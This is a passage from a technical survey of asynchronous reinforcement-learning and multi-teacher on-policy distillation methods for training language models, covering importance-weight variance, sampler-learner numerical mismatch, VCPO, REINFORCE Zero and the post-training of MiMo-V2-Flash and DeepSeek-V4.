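A 1,000-token rollout would have a weight of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, if every ratio were 1.01, and about 0.00004 if every ratio were 0.99. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the weight can still end up far from 1. If each token's log-ratio were an independent error of about 0.1 in either direction, the errors over 1,000 tokens would typically add up to about 3, which multiplies or divides the weight by more than 20. Reasoning models write far more than 1,000 tokens, so the total error would typically be larger.

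A few rollouts then dominate the batch. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. Weights of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give $10^2/65.5$, or about 1.5. The update then uses four rollouts but is about as noisy as an average over 1.5, because one rollout holds 80% of the total weight.

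Huang and colleagues then tracked a failed training run of Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, with rollouts 10 updates old and the weight limit that had delayed collapse longest in their tests. The effective sample size fell first. The gap between the sampling and current policies then widened sharply, and both the reward and the test accuracy dropped sharply. That order fits their explanation that a few heavily weighted rollouts destabilize the policy, but something else could also have driven the two policies apart and made the weights uneven in the process.

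### Truncating and masking the weights

PPO's clip only partly protects against large weights. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, the minimum in the formula is the unclipped term, so the token keeps its full gradient however large the ratio becomes.

Truncation replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. Masking sets those weights to zero instead, so the learner ignores the tokens or rollouts they belong to. Developers apply either method to single tokens or to whole rollouts. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, masks a rollout if its advantage is negative and the geometric mean of its ratios is past a threshold. Using the geometric mean keeps the ratios from compounding over the length of the rollout, so a thousand ratios of 1.01 count as 1.01.

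Methods that reduce large importance weights lower noise but introduce bias. A rollout gets a large weight when the current policy is much more likely to produce it than the old policy was, so reducing that weight shifts the weighted sample back towards the old policy.

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, work out what this tradeoff does to learning. With constants left out, their bound for $N$ updates at learning rate $\eta$ has the form

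$$\text{average of }\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\text{room for improvement}}{\eta N}+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert\text{bias}\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the estimated update. A small left-hand side means training has reached a point where small changes to the weights no longer raise the reward much. If a method keeps $\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2$ under a fixed limit however late the rollouts are, lateness can slow learning only through the bias from cutting the weights.

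He et al. therefore look for the smallest cut to the weights that keeps the updates bounded. Their method, group mass capping, shrinks all the weights in a group of rollouts by the same factor, but only if the group's average weight exceeds a limit. The table applies each method to the earlier weights with a limit of 2.

| Treatment | Resulting weights | Effective sample size | Average weight removed |
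|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Truncation | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Masking | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Group mass capping | 6.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The bound on the bias is proportional to the average weight removed, so it is lowest for group mass capping. But capping shrinks every weight equally, so the effective sample size doesn't change and the first rollout still determines the direction of the update. Truncation roughly doubles the effective sample size, but its bias bound is three times as large. Larger groups help capping because their average weight gets closer to 1, so the cap rarely applies. In tests on Qwen3 models, group mass capping scored highest among the methods that stayed stable at long delays.

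### VCPO's smaller steps

Huang and colleagues' own method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization or VCPO, takes smaller steps when the weights are uneven. Training programs commonly raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, since larger batches give less noisy updates. VCPO applies the same rule to the effective sample size:

$$\eta_{\text{used}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS share in this batch}}{\text{ESS share when training on-policy}}}.$$

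The share is the effective sample size divided by the number of rollouts. In the example, it is 1.5/4, or 0.38. If the on-policy share were 1, VCPO would take a step 62% as long as usual.

It also changes the baseline that the learner subtracts from the reward. An ordinary group average counts every rollout equally. VCPO derives the baseline that makes the update least noisy,

$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

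where $g_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability. Suppose the four gradients are equally long and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The ordinary baseline is 0.5, so the first rollout pushes the policy with a strength of 8 × 0.5 = 4. VCPO's baseline is about 0.98, and the push shrinks to 0.15. The dominant rollout has largely set its own baseline, which tames it but also discards most of what it could teach. The earlier guarantee that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged doesn't strictly hold here either, because the learner computes this one from the rollouts it is judging.

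VCPO stayed stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old in tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, where many clipping and masking methods did worse. On a long mathematics task with tool use, it matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. This speedup came at a lag of only 2 updates, so even a little asynchrony can save a lot of time. A run with truncated importance weights for whole rollouts collapsed on the same task.

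### The same weights, different probabilities

All these methods treat the age of the rollouts as the main problem. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the sampler and the learner can compute different probabilities even with identical weights, because their programs split up the same sums differently.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a small difference like this can also change which ones the token goes through.

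In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed truncated importance weights to correct for this mismatch, and several training libraries, including verl, adopted the fix.

In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch while training Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with no weight lag, using common software for the sampler and the learner. The typical mismatch on a token was 65% to 96% as large as the change in the token's probability from one update.

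The errors don't fully cancel over a rollout. The sampler is more likely to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the learner does, so the learner's log-probability on sampled tokens is on average lower than the sampler's, by the KL divergence from the sampler's distribution to the learner's. In normal training this gap was only 7% to 10% of the average mismatch, but it adds up because it has the same sign at every token. Just before collapse its share had grown to 51%.

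That run peaked near update 220. By update 300, its accuracy on AIME 2024 had fallen from 34.3% to 2.2%. A run with truncated token weights collapsed too. The model kept improving for all 300 updates with Unimatch, the researchers' system for making the sampler and learner agree bit for bit.

vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), from the developers of a widely used sampler program, relays a similar case. The company Fireworks trained GLM-5.2 with mismatched programs and found that clipping threw away about 45% of the tokens. The reward collapsed around update 20. When Fireworks matched the arithmetic, no tokens were clipped and training was stable. In the failed run, the safeguard was dropping tokens because of rounding, which is a good reason to check the arithmetic before tuning the clip.

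### REINFORCE Zero

In November 2026, NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact published REINFORCE Zero, which builds a whole training method on this diagnosis. The name refers to REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient from 1992. A token's importance weight splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{learner, new weights}}{\text{sampler, old weights}}=\frac{\text{learner, new weights}}{\text{learner, old weights}}\times\frac{\text{learner, old weights}}{\text{sampler, old weights}}.$$

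The first factor on the right is weight lag and the second is numerical mismatch. Shen and colleagues report that weight lag changes smoothly and that ordinary importance weights can control it. They find that the mismatch fluctuates and continues to cause problems even with importance weights applied.

REINFORCE Zero first aligns the kernels, the low-level programs that run each operation on the chips, so that the second factor is exactly 1. The learner then multiplies each token's update by its importance weight, with no clipping, and doesn't reject any samples for being too far off-policy.

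This method trained stably for 20,000 updates and produced the tool-use result at a staleness of 64 mentioned earlier. Its training-step throughput was 2.40 times that of synchronous training with the same aligned kernels. VCPO's 2.5 measures the time to reach a given accuracy instead, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which method learns faster.

Alignment used to slow training too much for most production runs. Zhu and colleagues found that making both programs add numbers in the same order could reduce training throughput by up to 91%. As recently as September, Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, called complete removal of the mismatch impractical. Newer results make that objection much weaker. Shen and colleagues aligned DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an 8.7% loss of rollout throughput. Unimatch lets each program add numbers in its own order.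 It either splits up the work so that partial sums aren't needed or adds the partial sums as integers, so that their order doesn't affect the result. Its training steps took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as those of the unmodified programs.

### Is alignment enough?

There is strong evidence that mismatch alone can make a run collapse, because Zhu and colleagues saw the collapse without any stale rollouts and prevented it by changing only the arithmetic. Whether mismatch causes much of the instability in highly asynchronous training is less clear. The mismatch on a token is smaller than the effect of one update, so after 64 updates weight lag should have a much larger effect than mismatch. The one-sided error doesn't show which of the two is responsible, since it appears whenever the sampling and current policies differ.

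Persistence explains the harm better. Ryabinin argues that most of it comes from drift, a bias between sampler and learner that builds up with every update. As the earlier argument for baselines showed, the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero only over the policy's own choices. When a slightly different program makes the choices, they leave a small push unrelated to the reward. Ryabinin's method, score centering, adds a term that cancels the drift. On models of up to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat importance weighting when the sampler used low-precision numbers. For stale rollouts, combining it with importance weights worked better than using the weights alone. Drift can therefore do harm that reweighting misses, but developers may be able to correct it without making the sampler and learner match.

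The theory from He and colleagues partly supports REINFORCE Zero. If late rollouts do harm through the bias from cutting weights, a method that doesn't cut them avoids that harm. But it also gives up the limit on the size of the updates, so it depends on the weights staying moderate. This is easier for REINFORCE Zero because it weights each token separately, so it never multiplies 1,000 ratios of 1.01 into a weight of about 21,000. In exchange, it relies on the approximation described earlier, which ignores that the old policy also wrote the text before the token. VCPO weights whole rollouts, so it has to handle the full product. Some of the disagreement over whether weights need limiting therefore arises because some methods weight tokens and others weight whole rollouts.

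The effect of lag also depends on the learning rate. Sixty-four small updates can change a policy less than eight large ones, so training that succeeds at a lag of 64 updates in one set-up may fail at the same lag in another.

VCPO's experiments don't isolate the effect of age either. Huang and colleagues regard some mismatch as inevitable and allow for it in their on-policy reference, so mismatch may have contributed to the collapses they saw. Running VCPO and REINFORCE Zero on the same model with aligned kernels, at lags up to 128, would show how much instability age causes on its own.

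Alignment also can't update the advantage. Suppose an old version of the policy chose a promising first step in a proof, then botched the algebra. The verifier gives the rollout a reward of 0, and the first step gets a negative advantage. The current policy might do the algebra correctly, but an importance weight on the first step only adjusts for how often the current policy would take that step. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call this advantage staleness. (A teacher that scores each token doesn't have to wait for the ending, which is one reason AsyncOPD studies its staleness separately.)

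If the correct weight is $\rho$ and the correct advantage is $A$, and the learner's versions are off by $\Delta$ and $e$, the error in their product is

$$(\rho+\Delta)(A+e)-\rho A=\Delta A+\rho e+\Delta e.$$

The last term means that the two errors can reinforce or offset each other, so developers should tune the two corrections together. COPC masks tokens with extreme ratios and uses an additional model to estimate advantages, applying importance weights to what happened later in the rollout. It beat the best asynchronous baseline by 2.0 points on mathematics with tools and by 2.8 on search tasks, where most of the other methods collapsed late in training. The gains held at a staleness of 64, and its steps ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO's. Removing the advantage correction lowered the scores on both kinds of task. REINFORCE Zero shows that a model can learn at the same lag without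 this correction, but COPC's results suggest that adding it may improve accuracy even when training is already stable.

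## MiMo-V2-Flash: teacher, verifier and staleness correction in one update

Even when late rollouts are handled better, the verifier still gives only one reward per rollout, which a teacher can supplement by scoring each token. The training update for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, described in a January 2026 technical report, combines the teacher's score, the verifier's reward and an importance weight for late rollouts.

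### From MiniLLM to Thinking Machines

Two papers from 2023 brought on-policy distillation to language models. In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues trained the student on text it generated itself, using a policy gradient to lower the reverse KL to a teacher. Agarwal and colleagues' method, GKD, allowed other divergences and mixtures of student-generated and prewritten text.

The Qwen3 technical report of 2025 showed that on-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. Both methods started from a model that had already learned to imitate a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

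Thinking Machines' October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced this result in a simpler set-up. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. The company extrapolated from its fine-tuning results and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

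On that estimate, on-policy distillation needs about 9 times less computation than imitation if the 2 million answers already exist. The difference is closer to 18 times in GPU-hours, because a teacher can score many tokens in parallel. It reaches about 30 times if the teacher also has to generate the answers for imitation. All three figures depend on the extrapolated curve, and none includes the computation used to train the teacher.

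The same post gives an example of what a teacher's scores miss. A student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but it barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer was easy to predict from the text before it. A verifier would have rejected the answer. Thinking Machines left combining teacher scores with task rewards to future research.

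### Xiaomi's three stages

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion weights and uses 15 billion of them for each token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes what Xiaomi calls the "see-saw" effect, in which training a model on one skill makes it worse at another. To avoid this, Xiaomi trained the skills separately and combined them at the end.

In the first stage, Xiaomi fine-tuned the pre-trained model on millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, code and tool use. Both the teachers and the student start from the resulting checkpoint.

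In the second stage, Xiaomi trained a set of specialist models, mostly with reinforcement learning and each with a verifier suited to its subject. For mathematics and code, programs and a judging model compared answers with known solutions. For software repair, the model edited real code in about 120,000 environments, and unit tests determined its reward. For web pages, a judging model graded appearance and function from a video of the finished page in use. Helpfulness and safety have no definite right answers, so a judging model graded responses against a written rubric.

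The third stage is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The student writes a rollout for each prompt, and a single teacher, chosen by the prompt's subject, scores every token. The teacher is a specialist in that subject or a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, which Xiaomi used where no specialist did better. With this copy as the teacher, the log-ratio starts at zero and turns negative on tokens that the student begins to overuse, which tends to keep the student close to where it started.

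### The combined advantage

With $y$ for a rollout of $|y|$ tokens and the text before each token left out of the notation, the student minimizes

$$-\,\text{average over rollouts of}\;\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t\,\hat A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t).$$

The learner treats $w_t$ and $\hat A_t$ as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient, so this is the general update from the beginning, averaged over each rollout's length. The importance weight is

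$$w_t=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} & \text{if the ratio lies between } \epsilon_{\text{low}} \text{ and } \epsilon_{\text{high}},\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the advantage adds the two judgements together:

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}+\alpha\,\hat A_{\text{verifier}}.$$

The verifier's advantage can come from GRPO, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts.

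In the earlier example, the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.40, the log-ratio is 0.69 and the importance weight is 0.8. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the verifier's advantage is +1 for an accepted rollout and −1 for a rejected one. The token's push is then 0.8 × (0.69 + 0.5) ≈ 0.95 if the rollout is accepted and 0.8 × (0.69 − 0.5) ≈ 0.15 if it is rejected. The table also shows the case where the teacher gives the token a probability of only 0.10.

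| Teacher's probability | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.95 |

When the teacher and verifier disagree here, the teacher's term sets the direction of the update and the verifier's term reduces its size. The update therefore still reinforces a token with a positive log-ratio in a rejected rollout, but only slightly. This is reasonable, because the token may well be a good step that came before a mistake.

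The verifier's term outweighs the teacher's on tokens where teacher and student assign similar probabilities. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a verifier advantage of ±1, the two probabilities must differ by less than a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The wrong answer about the ice cubes would be such a token. Its log-ratio is close to zero, so the verifier's negative advantage would lower its probability. The same penalty would apply to every other token in the rollout, and good tokens would escape it only where the teacher's log-ratio was large enough to offset it.

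Adding the verifier also changes where training ends up. Many reinforcement-learning programs already subtract a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and Thinking Machines notes that on-policy distillation only requires replacing the starting model in that penalty with a teacher. Take a choice between one right and one wrong answer, with a raw reward of 1 or 0 in place of the GRPO advantage. The policy that maximizes the combined score has probabilities proportional to

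$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,e^{\alpha R(y)}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the two terms are 0.6 × 1.65 = 0.99 and 0.4, so the student settles at 71% accuracy, compared with 60% under distillation alone.

### Late rollouts and teacher scoring

Setting the weight to zero outside the bounds masks individual tokens. If the bounds were 0.5 and 2, a token whose probability had risen from 0.10 to 0.25 since sampling would have a ratio of 2.5, so it would have no effect on the update, whatever the sign of its advantage.

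Xiaomi also reduced the numerical mismatch between sampler and learner. MiMo-V2-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, so the sampler records which sub-networks each token used, and the learner uses the same ones. The sampler pauses very long rollouts partway and continues them in a later training step. Xiaomi limits both the staleness of these partial rollouts and their share of each batch.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a group including several Xiaomi researchers, reports that scoring by the teachers added almost no measurable training time. Each teacher runs as a separate service, and the training program sends each rollout to the right teacher as soon as the student finishes it. In the earlier timetable, the teacher could start scoring the seven short rollouts at minute 2, while the sampler was still writing the long one.

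### MiMo-V2-Flash's results

The technical report compares the student before and after the third stage with the best available teacher for each test. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
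| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or slightly beat its teachers in mathematics and programming, but on web search it closed only about a third of the gap to its teacher. The search teacher was also the only specialist in the comparison that Xiaomi had trained by fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In creative writing, the best teacher was the earlier copy of the student, and the student still lost 3.9 points.

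These scores don't show how much the verifier contributed. The technical report separately compares three runs on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, one using only the verifier's reward, one using only the teachers, and one using both. Xiaomi presents this comparison as evidence for multi-teacher distillation over ordinary reinforcement learning, but doesn't quantify what the verifier adds to the teachers. The comparison also covers only mathematics and code, where checks are most reliable.

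### The controlled comparison

Ma and colleagues compared the method with its alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. They fine-tuned one starting checkpoint and trained three teachers from it, for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Their distillation loss uses only the teacher log-ratio, limited to between −5 and 5, as the advantage. It has no verifier term, so the experiment tests the teachers alone and not MiMo-V2-Flash's combined update.

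To compare subjects with different amounts of room for improvement, they rescaled each score so that the starting student gets 0 and the subject's own teacher gets 1:

$$\tilde s=\frac{s-s_{\text{student}}}{s_{\text{teacher}}-s_{\text{student}}}.$$

In software engineering, for example, the student started at 35.8% and reached 50.4% after distillation, while the teacher reached 51.2%. The student therefore gained 14.6 of the 15.4 points between its starting score and the teacher's, a ratio of 0.95. The last column below averages the three subjects.

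| Method | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the teachers' weights | 39.6 | 0.328 |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 47.8 | 0.775 |
| Imitate the teachers' rollouts | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| Add the teachers' weight changes to the student | 48.8 | 0.857 |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 50.4 | 0.937 |

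The difference between 0.937 and 0.824 is some of the best evidence on exposure bias, because both students learned from the same teachers. The student that imitated the teachers' rollouts slightly exceeded its teacher in instruction following but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where tasks ran to as many as 50 turns and exposure bias should do the most harm. The two methods also give the student a different training signal at each token, so exposure bias may not explain all of the difference.

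The lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less certain. Most of it comes from software engineering, where the two models scored 50.4% and 48.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues ran each of the benchmark's 500 tasks once, so the difference is 8 tasks. The model trained with mixed reinforcement learning scored higher on AIME 2025.

Once the teachers were trained, distillation also reached their level with far fewer samples, about 25,000 in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject. But training the three teachers had already taken about 500,000 rollouts, roughly as many as the whole mixed run. The main benefit is therefore organizational, because separate teams can train the teachers at the same time and a failed run in one subject doesn't force the others to restart.

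### A stronger teacher that made the student worse

Ma and colleagues then replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. They left the other teachers, the data and the training settings unchanged.

| Mathematics teacher | Loss | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from the student's checkpoint | Sampled token | 51.5 | 65.3 |
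| Trained from the student's checkpoint | Teacher's top 64 tokens | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Sampled token | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Teacher's top 64 tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The student had scored 54.5% on AIME 2026 before training, so training with the stronger teacher made it worse. With the loss that compares probabilities over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training broke down around update 18 and the student lost nearly all its mathematical ability.

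At the start of training, the reverse KL per token between student and teacher was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the same-origin teacher, which was trained from the student's own checkpoint. Much of what the student wrote was unlikely under the outside teacher, so most of the strong scores were negative. Negative scores don't indicate which token would be better, and the student's choices narrowed as training went on. This fits the slow decline with the sampled-token loss, but it doesn't explain why the top-64 loss, which does indicate better tokens, failed so much faster.

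The experiment also can't separate the effect of shared origin from that of closeness, since the outside teacher lacked both. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer comparison, with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models at two sizes as students. At each size, it compares a sibling teacher, made by training the student's own checkpoint with reinforcement learning, with a larger teacher from the same family. The 7B student's sibling was AceReason. The larger teachers scored higher on mathematics tests, but their students barely improved, while the siblings' students improved substantially.

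Hong and colleagues explain this by splitting the size of an update into three factors:

$$\lVert u\rVert^2=P\times A\times C.$$

$P$ measures how strongly teacher and student disagree. $A$, accessibility, measures how much a given disagreement can move the student's weights. $C$, coherence, measures how closely the weight changes from different tokens align. For two tokens with equally large changes, $C$ is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite, in which case they cancel and the weights don't move. If $A$ or $C$ is low, the student can learn very little from the teacher even when they disagree strongly.

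The sibling teachers tended to correct the student most strongly at the start of sentences and at decisions about how to proceed, while the larger teachers' strongest corrections fell more often on digits and recalled facts. Reinforcement learning seems to have mainly changed how the siblings organize their reasoning, which a student with the same underlying knowledge can copy.

Training the student on teacher-written text first can make up for some of the distance. Hong and colleagues did this with weak Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 students. With enough of this training, later on-policy distillation raised their scores on AIME problems substantially, even when the initial training had improved accuracy very little. The Thinking Machines experiment followed the same order. It also used Qwen3-8B, which was trained from the same base model as the student, as the teacher because it worked slightly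 better than the 32B model whose compute was used in the comparison.

The evidence thus favours choosing a teacher for its closeness to the student rather than its ability, and a shared origin is the easiest way to get that closeness. The drawback is that a shared origin is also a condition for passing on hidden traits.

### Going beyond the first teachers

A student that only matches its teachers can't improve much once it has caught up. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a second round. They started new mathematics and instruction-following teachers from the distilled student, trained them with reinforcement learning, and distilled them back into the student. The new teachers scored 1.030 on the original scale, and the student rose from 0.937 to 0.986. Its software engineering score stayed almost level, at 50.2%, as there was no second teacher in that area. They did not test whether the same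 amount of extra reinforcement learning on the student alone would have done as well.

Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *M3OPD-Reasoner*. They trained three teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, one each for science images, visual perception and video, and distilled them into one student with no task reward in the loss. The student nearly matched each teacher in that teacher's subject. Reinforcement learning on the same 193,000 prompts then improved the student without collapse. The sampler ran at most two updates ahead of the learner.

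Developers can use a verifier in the same update as the teachers, as in MiMo-V2-Flash, or in a separate stage afterwards. They can try the first arrangement with Miles, an open training framework that lets a student learn from task feedback and teacher scores together (LMSYS, 2026). No experiment covered here compares the two arrangements on the same model.

### Objections to one teacher per prompt

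The practice of sending each prompt to one teacher has spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among models whose developers have adopted multi-teacher distillation. Several groups have since questioned how the practice divides the teaching among teachers.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, found that multi-teacher distillation can give poor results even when every prompt goes to the right teacher. They trained a 3B student with teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following, using the correct subject label for every prompt. Plain multi-teacher distillation recovered only 35.6% of the three teachers' improvement, and mixed reinforcement learning recovered 49.3%. Adding the teachers' weight changes to the student, without further training, recovered 71.7%.

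They traced the problem mainly to rollout length. Instruction-following tasks made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the gradient, because their answers are short. Subjects also converge at different speeds, so a balanced mixture soon becomes unbalanced. Conflict between the teachers did not seem to be the main cause.

Open-MOPD gives each subject a target share of the token weight, shifts weight towards subjects where the student and teacher still differ most, and recomputes the student's probabilities before every update. In the running example, recomputing gives a log-ratio of 0.69 instead of 0.47. Together, the three changes raised recovery to 83.4%.

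This looks hard to reconcile with the 0.937 that Ma and colleagues reported for the plain method. Differences in how the two groups average their losses may partly explain the discrepancy. Ma and colleagues, like Xiaomi, divide each rollout's summed loss by its length, so a short answer counts as much as a long one, whereas the plain method that Gao and colleagues diagnosed weights every token equally. Gao and colleagues also used a student a tenth of the size and took several updates from each batch of rollouts.

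Other researchers change which prompts the student sees. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes D³-MOPD, which samples a subject more often when its remaining KL is large and falling quickly, and sets a minimum share for every subject. *Janus-MOPD* (2026) points out that D³-MOPD and Open-MOPD still give each prompt a single fixed teacher.

*MOPD-Router* drops that rule, arguing that many training prompts have no reliable subject label and that a mathematics prompt may also need help with code or formatting. In its best method, ExpertAlign, every teacher scores every token. The method then compares two lists of log-probability changes for each teacher, both covering the student's 16 most likely tokens. The first list holds the changes that the teacher's own specialist training produced, and the second holds the changes that would turn the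 student's current probabilities into the teacher's. The teacher's weight grows with the cosine of the angle between the lists, and a teacher whose lists point in opposing directions is left out.

Suppose specialist training raised the log-probability of a token by 0.5 and the student has already raised it by 0.8 from the same starting point. The teacher would now push the student's log-probability down by 0.3, the opposite direction from its specialist training. If the other tokens showed the same pattern, ExpertAlign would ignore that teacher. When the student is identical to the model the teachers came from, the two lists are equal for every teacher. The method therefore begins by averaging the teachers and only starts to choose between them as the student learns.

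With a 4B student, ExpertAlign averaged 54.6% over nine tests, compared with 50.6% for one teacher per prompt and 52.4% for Open-MOPD. Restricting it to the teacher for the prompt's subject lowered the average by 2.75 points, which is good evidence that the other teachers help. Keeping the teachers' weights constant through each rollout lowered it by 1.97 points. Training required 18% more resources per token than with fixed assignment. The method also needs teachers that share a known starting model.

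Giving more weight to the most confident teacher worked no better than fixed assignment in these tests, because the mathematics teacher was nearly always the most confident. In *Compatibility Matters*, however, Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model in which confidence is a useful guide when the teachers are equally close to the student, and closeness is the better guide when they are equally confident. They also tried assigning teachers by section, such as a reasoning teacher for the planning and a specialist for the code that follows. On some tasks, switching teachers within a rollout raised the chance of at least one success in several attempts by more than 10 percentage points.

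Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, which applies however the teacher is chosen. In *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, they argue that the sign of the log-ratio can be misleading. Suppose a teacher gives three good tokens a probability of 1/3 each, and the student gives one of them 0.5. If the student samples that token, the log-ratio is ln((1/3)/0.5), about −0.41, and the update discourages a good token. Conversely, if the teacher gives a poor token a probability of 0.02 and the student gives it 0.01, the update encourages it.

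Their remedy compares the token's probability with the teacher's uncertainty at that point. With $H$ for the entropy of the teacher's distribution, the teacher's support for token $x$ is

$$s(x)=\min\!\big(1,\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,e^{H}\big).$$

The learner keeps a positive update with probability $s$ and a negative one with probability $1-s$. When three continuations are equally likely, $e^{H}$ is 3 and $s$ is 1, so the learner drops the negative update. Combined with extra sampling at a higher temperature, this filtering raised average general ability over standard multi-teacher distillation by 4.48% in a role-playing model and 7.86% in a medical one.

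Whether the first case is an error depends on the goal. If the student is meant to copy the teacher's distribution, it should lower 0.5 to one third. But a score for one sampled token doesn't direct the freed probability to the other two good continuations. Full-vocabulary distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, can do that.

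## DeepSeek-V4: more than ten teachers and interruptible rollouts

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can handle contexts of up to a million tokens, so a single rollout can run for hours and may well be interrupted before it ends.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes post-training that mostly follows DeepSeek-V3.2, with one large change. V3.2 had a mixed reinforcement learning stage, which trained one model on many kinds of task at once. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models.

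DeepSeek made each specialist by fine-tuning the pre-trained model on examples from one field, such as mathematics, coding or tool use, and then training it with GRPO on rewards for that field. It also trained separate specialists to reason at different lengths, using different length penalties and context limits. The finished student can switch between these reasoning lengths. On the February 2026 HMMT mathematics competition, V4-Pro scores 31.7% when it answers without reasoning first, 94.0% in its High mode and 95.2% in its Max mode.

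These scores describe the finished model. The report contains no ablations of the new pipeline, which would change one design choice at a time. DeepSeek gives reasons for dropping the mixed stage, for its choice of judge and for its distillation loss, but no evidence for them, so any support has to come from other groups. Its case for how it handles interruptions is stronger because it follows from arithmetic.

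### Combining the specialists

With $q_i$ for the next-token distribution of teacher $i$, the student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,q_i\big)$$

on rollouts it writes itself. Each term is the reverse KL between the student and one teacher, and $w_i$ reflects how important DeepSeek considers that teacher.

Taken literally, the sum asks the student to match every teacher on every prompt. The distribution that minimizes it would be a weighted geometric mean of the teachers,

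$$\pi(v)\;\propto\;\prod_i q_i(v)^{\,w_i/\sum_j w_j}.$$

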